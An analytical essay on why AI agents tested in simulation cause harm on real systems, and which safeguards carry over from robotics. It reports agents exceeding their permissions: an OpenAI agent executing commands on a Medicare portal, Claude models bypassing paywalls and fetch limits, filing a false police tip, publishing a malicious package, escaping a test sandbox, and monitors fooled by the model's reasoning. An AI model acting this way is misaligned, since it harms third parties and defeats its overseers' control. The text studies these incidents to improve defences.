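These error rates measure operational errors rather than harm, and newer models have since superseded the ones tested. The rates don't separate badly formed calls from well-formed calls with the wrong content, such as a refund to the wrong customer. The second kind is more dangerous, because a service that rejects a badly formed call usually does nothing. Still, a test in one setting can be a poor guide to another, since GPT-5 had the second-highest error rate in English and the lowest in Chinese.

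### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that the company's models accessed government websites without authorisation "during internal training and evaluation". Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that, according to officials, the agent was working on a health research task.

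An OpenAI agent found a way to make an Australian Medicare portal's server run instructions sent through its public reporting interface, without a private account or password, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on reporting by the Guardian. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent reached non-public files as well as public ones. OpenAI found no evidence that it reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

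In its apology, OpenAI describes the setting and admits that the access was unauthorised, but it doesn't give a cause or say that the model mistook the portal for a test system. If the task was to find health statistics, a real portal was a sensible place to look, and the fault lay in how the model got in.

OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August while reviewing old activity after another incident. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The company has since promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force (The Straits Times, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, 2026). Its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry that new measures would prevent a repeat. Australia now plans to create an AI safety regulator.

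A team that stages its first runs relies on seeing each failure before it starts the next run. This is easier in robotics, where people notice when a robot falls over. OpenAI took about two months to notice this breach in its own records.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by its model Claude:

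- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall "someone matching the description in the area". It left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

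Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It notified the agencies, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The pseudonymous commentator claudenews (2026) gives a second-hand account of the cause in *Anthropic's sandbox just touched the real internet*. Anthropic reportedly suspects that generous rewards in training may have taught its agents to treat finding a workaround as success.

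If that guess is right, it complicates one of the remedies that Liu and colleagues propose, which is to add random timeouts and failures to simulated tools and reward agents that recover from them. An agent should try again after a timeout, but it may need to stop when it meets a demand for payment or a password. If it meets only timeouts and failures in training, it could learn to push past those demands too. The simulations would also need obstacles where the agent is rewarded for stopping.

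### Were these failures of transfer?

In the Australian case, it is hard to separate the source environment from the target environment. OpenAI says the breach happened during training and evaluation, before any release. If the model was still learning from its actions, the breach was closer to unsafe exploration than to a first run, because the training environment was connected to the outside world. If OpenAI was only testing a model that was no longer learning, it counts as a first run on that website.

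Some of Claude's actions might have looked the same in a sandbox. An agent that dodges a fee on a mock website behaves no better than one that does so on a real website, but only the second makes someone lose money. Here the behavior transfers perfectly and only the harm changes. This is another example of the reward gap, because the simulator's reward didn't include that harm.

The police tip is harder to classify. Tests often require filling in a form, so Haiku may have treated the real one as part of an exercise, or it may simply have been completing its task. Anthropic's four categories don't settle the question because they describe actions, not beliefs.

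### Told that the internet was a simulation

Confusion between real and simulated systems played a clearer part in some earlier incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve secret information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. However, a misconfiguration gave Claude internet access, and in six of 141,006 runs it broke into the systems of real organisations.

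In one run, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public Python package registry, and fifteen real systems installed it. Early on, the model wrote in its reasoning that this would be an attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

Anthropic at first blamed false information in the prompt and thought it was arguably reasonable for the models to mistake real systems for simulated ones. In September, after further experiments, it withdrew much of that explanation. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of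 the model that saw the same tool results without the earlier history were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. Anthropic called this biased reasoning combined with a reckless willingness to continue.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It stopped its attack when it discovered the mistake, but in most reruns it carried on.

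Even an agent that reasons without bias could go wrong by acting on the more likely explanation. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 environments it meets are simulated, and it sees evidence that is 100 times as likely in a real one. The odds are still about ten to one in favor of a simulation, but a 9 percent chance of attacking a real company should be enough to stop the agent.

This kind of harm can happen without a misconfigured network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs when the UK AI Security Institute tested it with internet access deliberately switched on.

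### Can a simulated test predict real harm?

Anthropic's September assessment also compares a real incident with a simulated copy of it. In the copy, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The 30 percent figure is hard to apply to real systems. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. A model that does harm in 30 percent of the runs it concludes are simulated, and in no others, will do harm in 15 percent of real runs if it mistakes half of them for simulations. If it mistakes one in a hundred, it will do harm in 0.3 percent. The simulated test can't measure how often a model makes this mistake, because every run in the test is simulated.

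A language model can respond to signs that it is being tested, so a realistic simulation has to match deployment in those cues as well as in the tools. A robot's policy doesn't raise this difficulty, because it responds to sensor readings and will behave as it did in the simulator if the readings and physics match.

Anthropic did not find the problem in its tests before release because none of them combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was simulated or real.

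### Remedies that carry over

Permissions can limit harm in the way a cap on force does. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete a record, whatever its policy. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. But the restriction has to be enforced outside the model. In these incidents, telling the model in the prompt that it had no internet access did not restrict its access.

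An agent that can write code may also find a way through a software barrier, a weakness that a torque limiter doesn't have. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data.

Spending limits resemble the energy budgets that engineers give robots, but they restrict only actions that cost money. They would not stop an agent from sending a false tip to the police, for example. Mythos 5 tried to find money for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email provider.

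Designers can make many software actions reversible, but the harm can rarely be undone when a robot hits somebody. An agent can move files to a recycling bin instead of erasing them, or save an email as a draft for a person to send. This works as long as the effects stay inside a system that the designers control. Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A backup can restore deleted records, but nothing can reliably undo the copying. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, but it had already run on the 15 systems.

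Language-model agents can also use safety filters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a classifier can still share the policy's mistakes, as can a robot's filter trained in the same simulator as its policy. Anthropic found that monitors relying on the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A check on where network traffic is going doesn't depend on the model's explanation.

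A team can also expand an agent's access in stages. The agent might start with test accounts, then read a real account without changing it, then make changes that a person approves, and finally work alone for a few users. Staging is especially useful for software because a company can release the same agent to a million people in one day, so a million first runs can happen at once.

Supervised trials can still miss rare failures. Six harmful runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a team that watched 3,000 independent runs would have an 88 percent chance of seeing no harm. The average also doesn't show where the risk is concentrated. Four of the six harmful runs were attempts at the same exercise, and in the British test the rate was about one in five.

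### Remedies that do not

Most methods for making a robot's training cautious start from a physical model. Engineers can choose a plausible range for a floor's friction, but not for all the websites an agent might visit. SPiDR's penalty also depends on measuring how far apart two predicted states are, and in text that distance is a poor measure of danger. In one of Anthropic's exercises, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, so a harmless target and a dangerous one could have identical names.

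There is also no agreed measure of harm to set a limit on. Industrial robots have force limits based on pain, but nobody has an equivalent figure for a false police tip or a look at a non-public file. When Anthropic called the impact of its October cases minimal, claudenews asked, "Minimal for whom?" The harm can also depend on permission, since a break-in is an attack unless the owner has agreed to it as a security test. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised its attack, but an agent doesn't always get such clues.

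Finally, an agent may have no safe default action. Stopping is usually easier for software than for a walking robot, and it would have been the right choice in the incidents above. But an agent that stops after cancelling a customer's flight and before booking the replacement leaves the customer worse off than if it had never started. Database designers solve this by making linked changes succeed or fail together. An agent that deals with two separate companies usually can't do that, so its designers must decide beforehand which step comes first and who finishes the job if the agent stops halfway.
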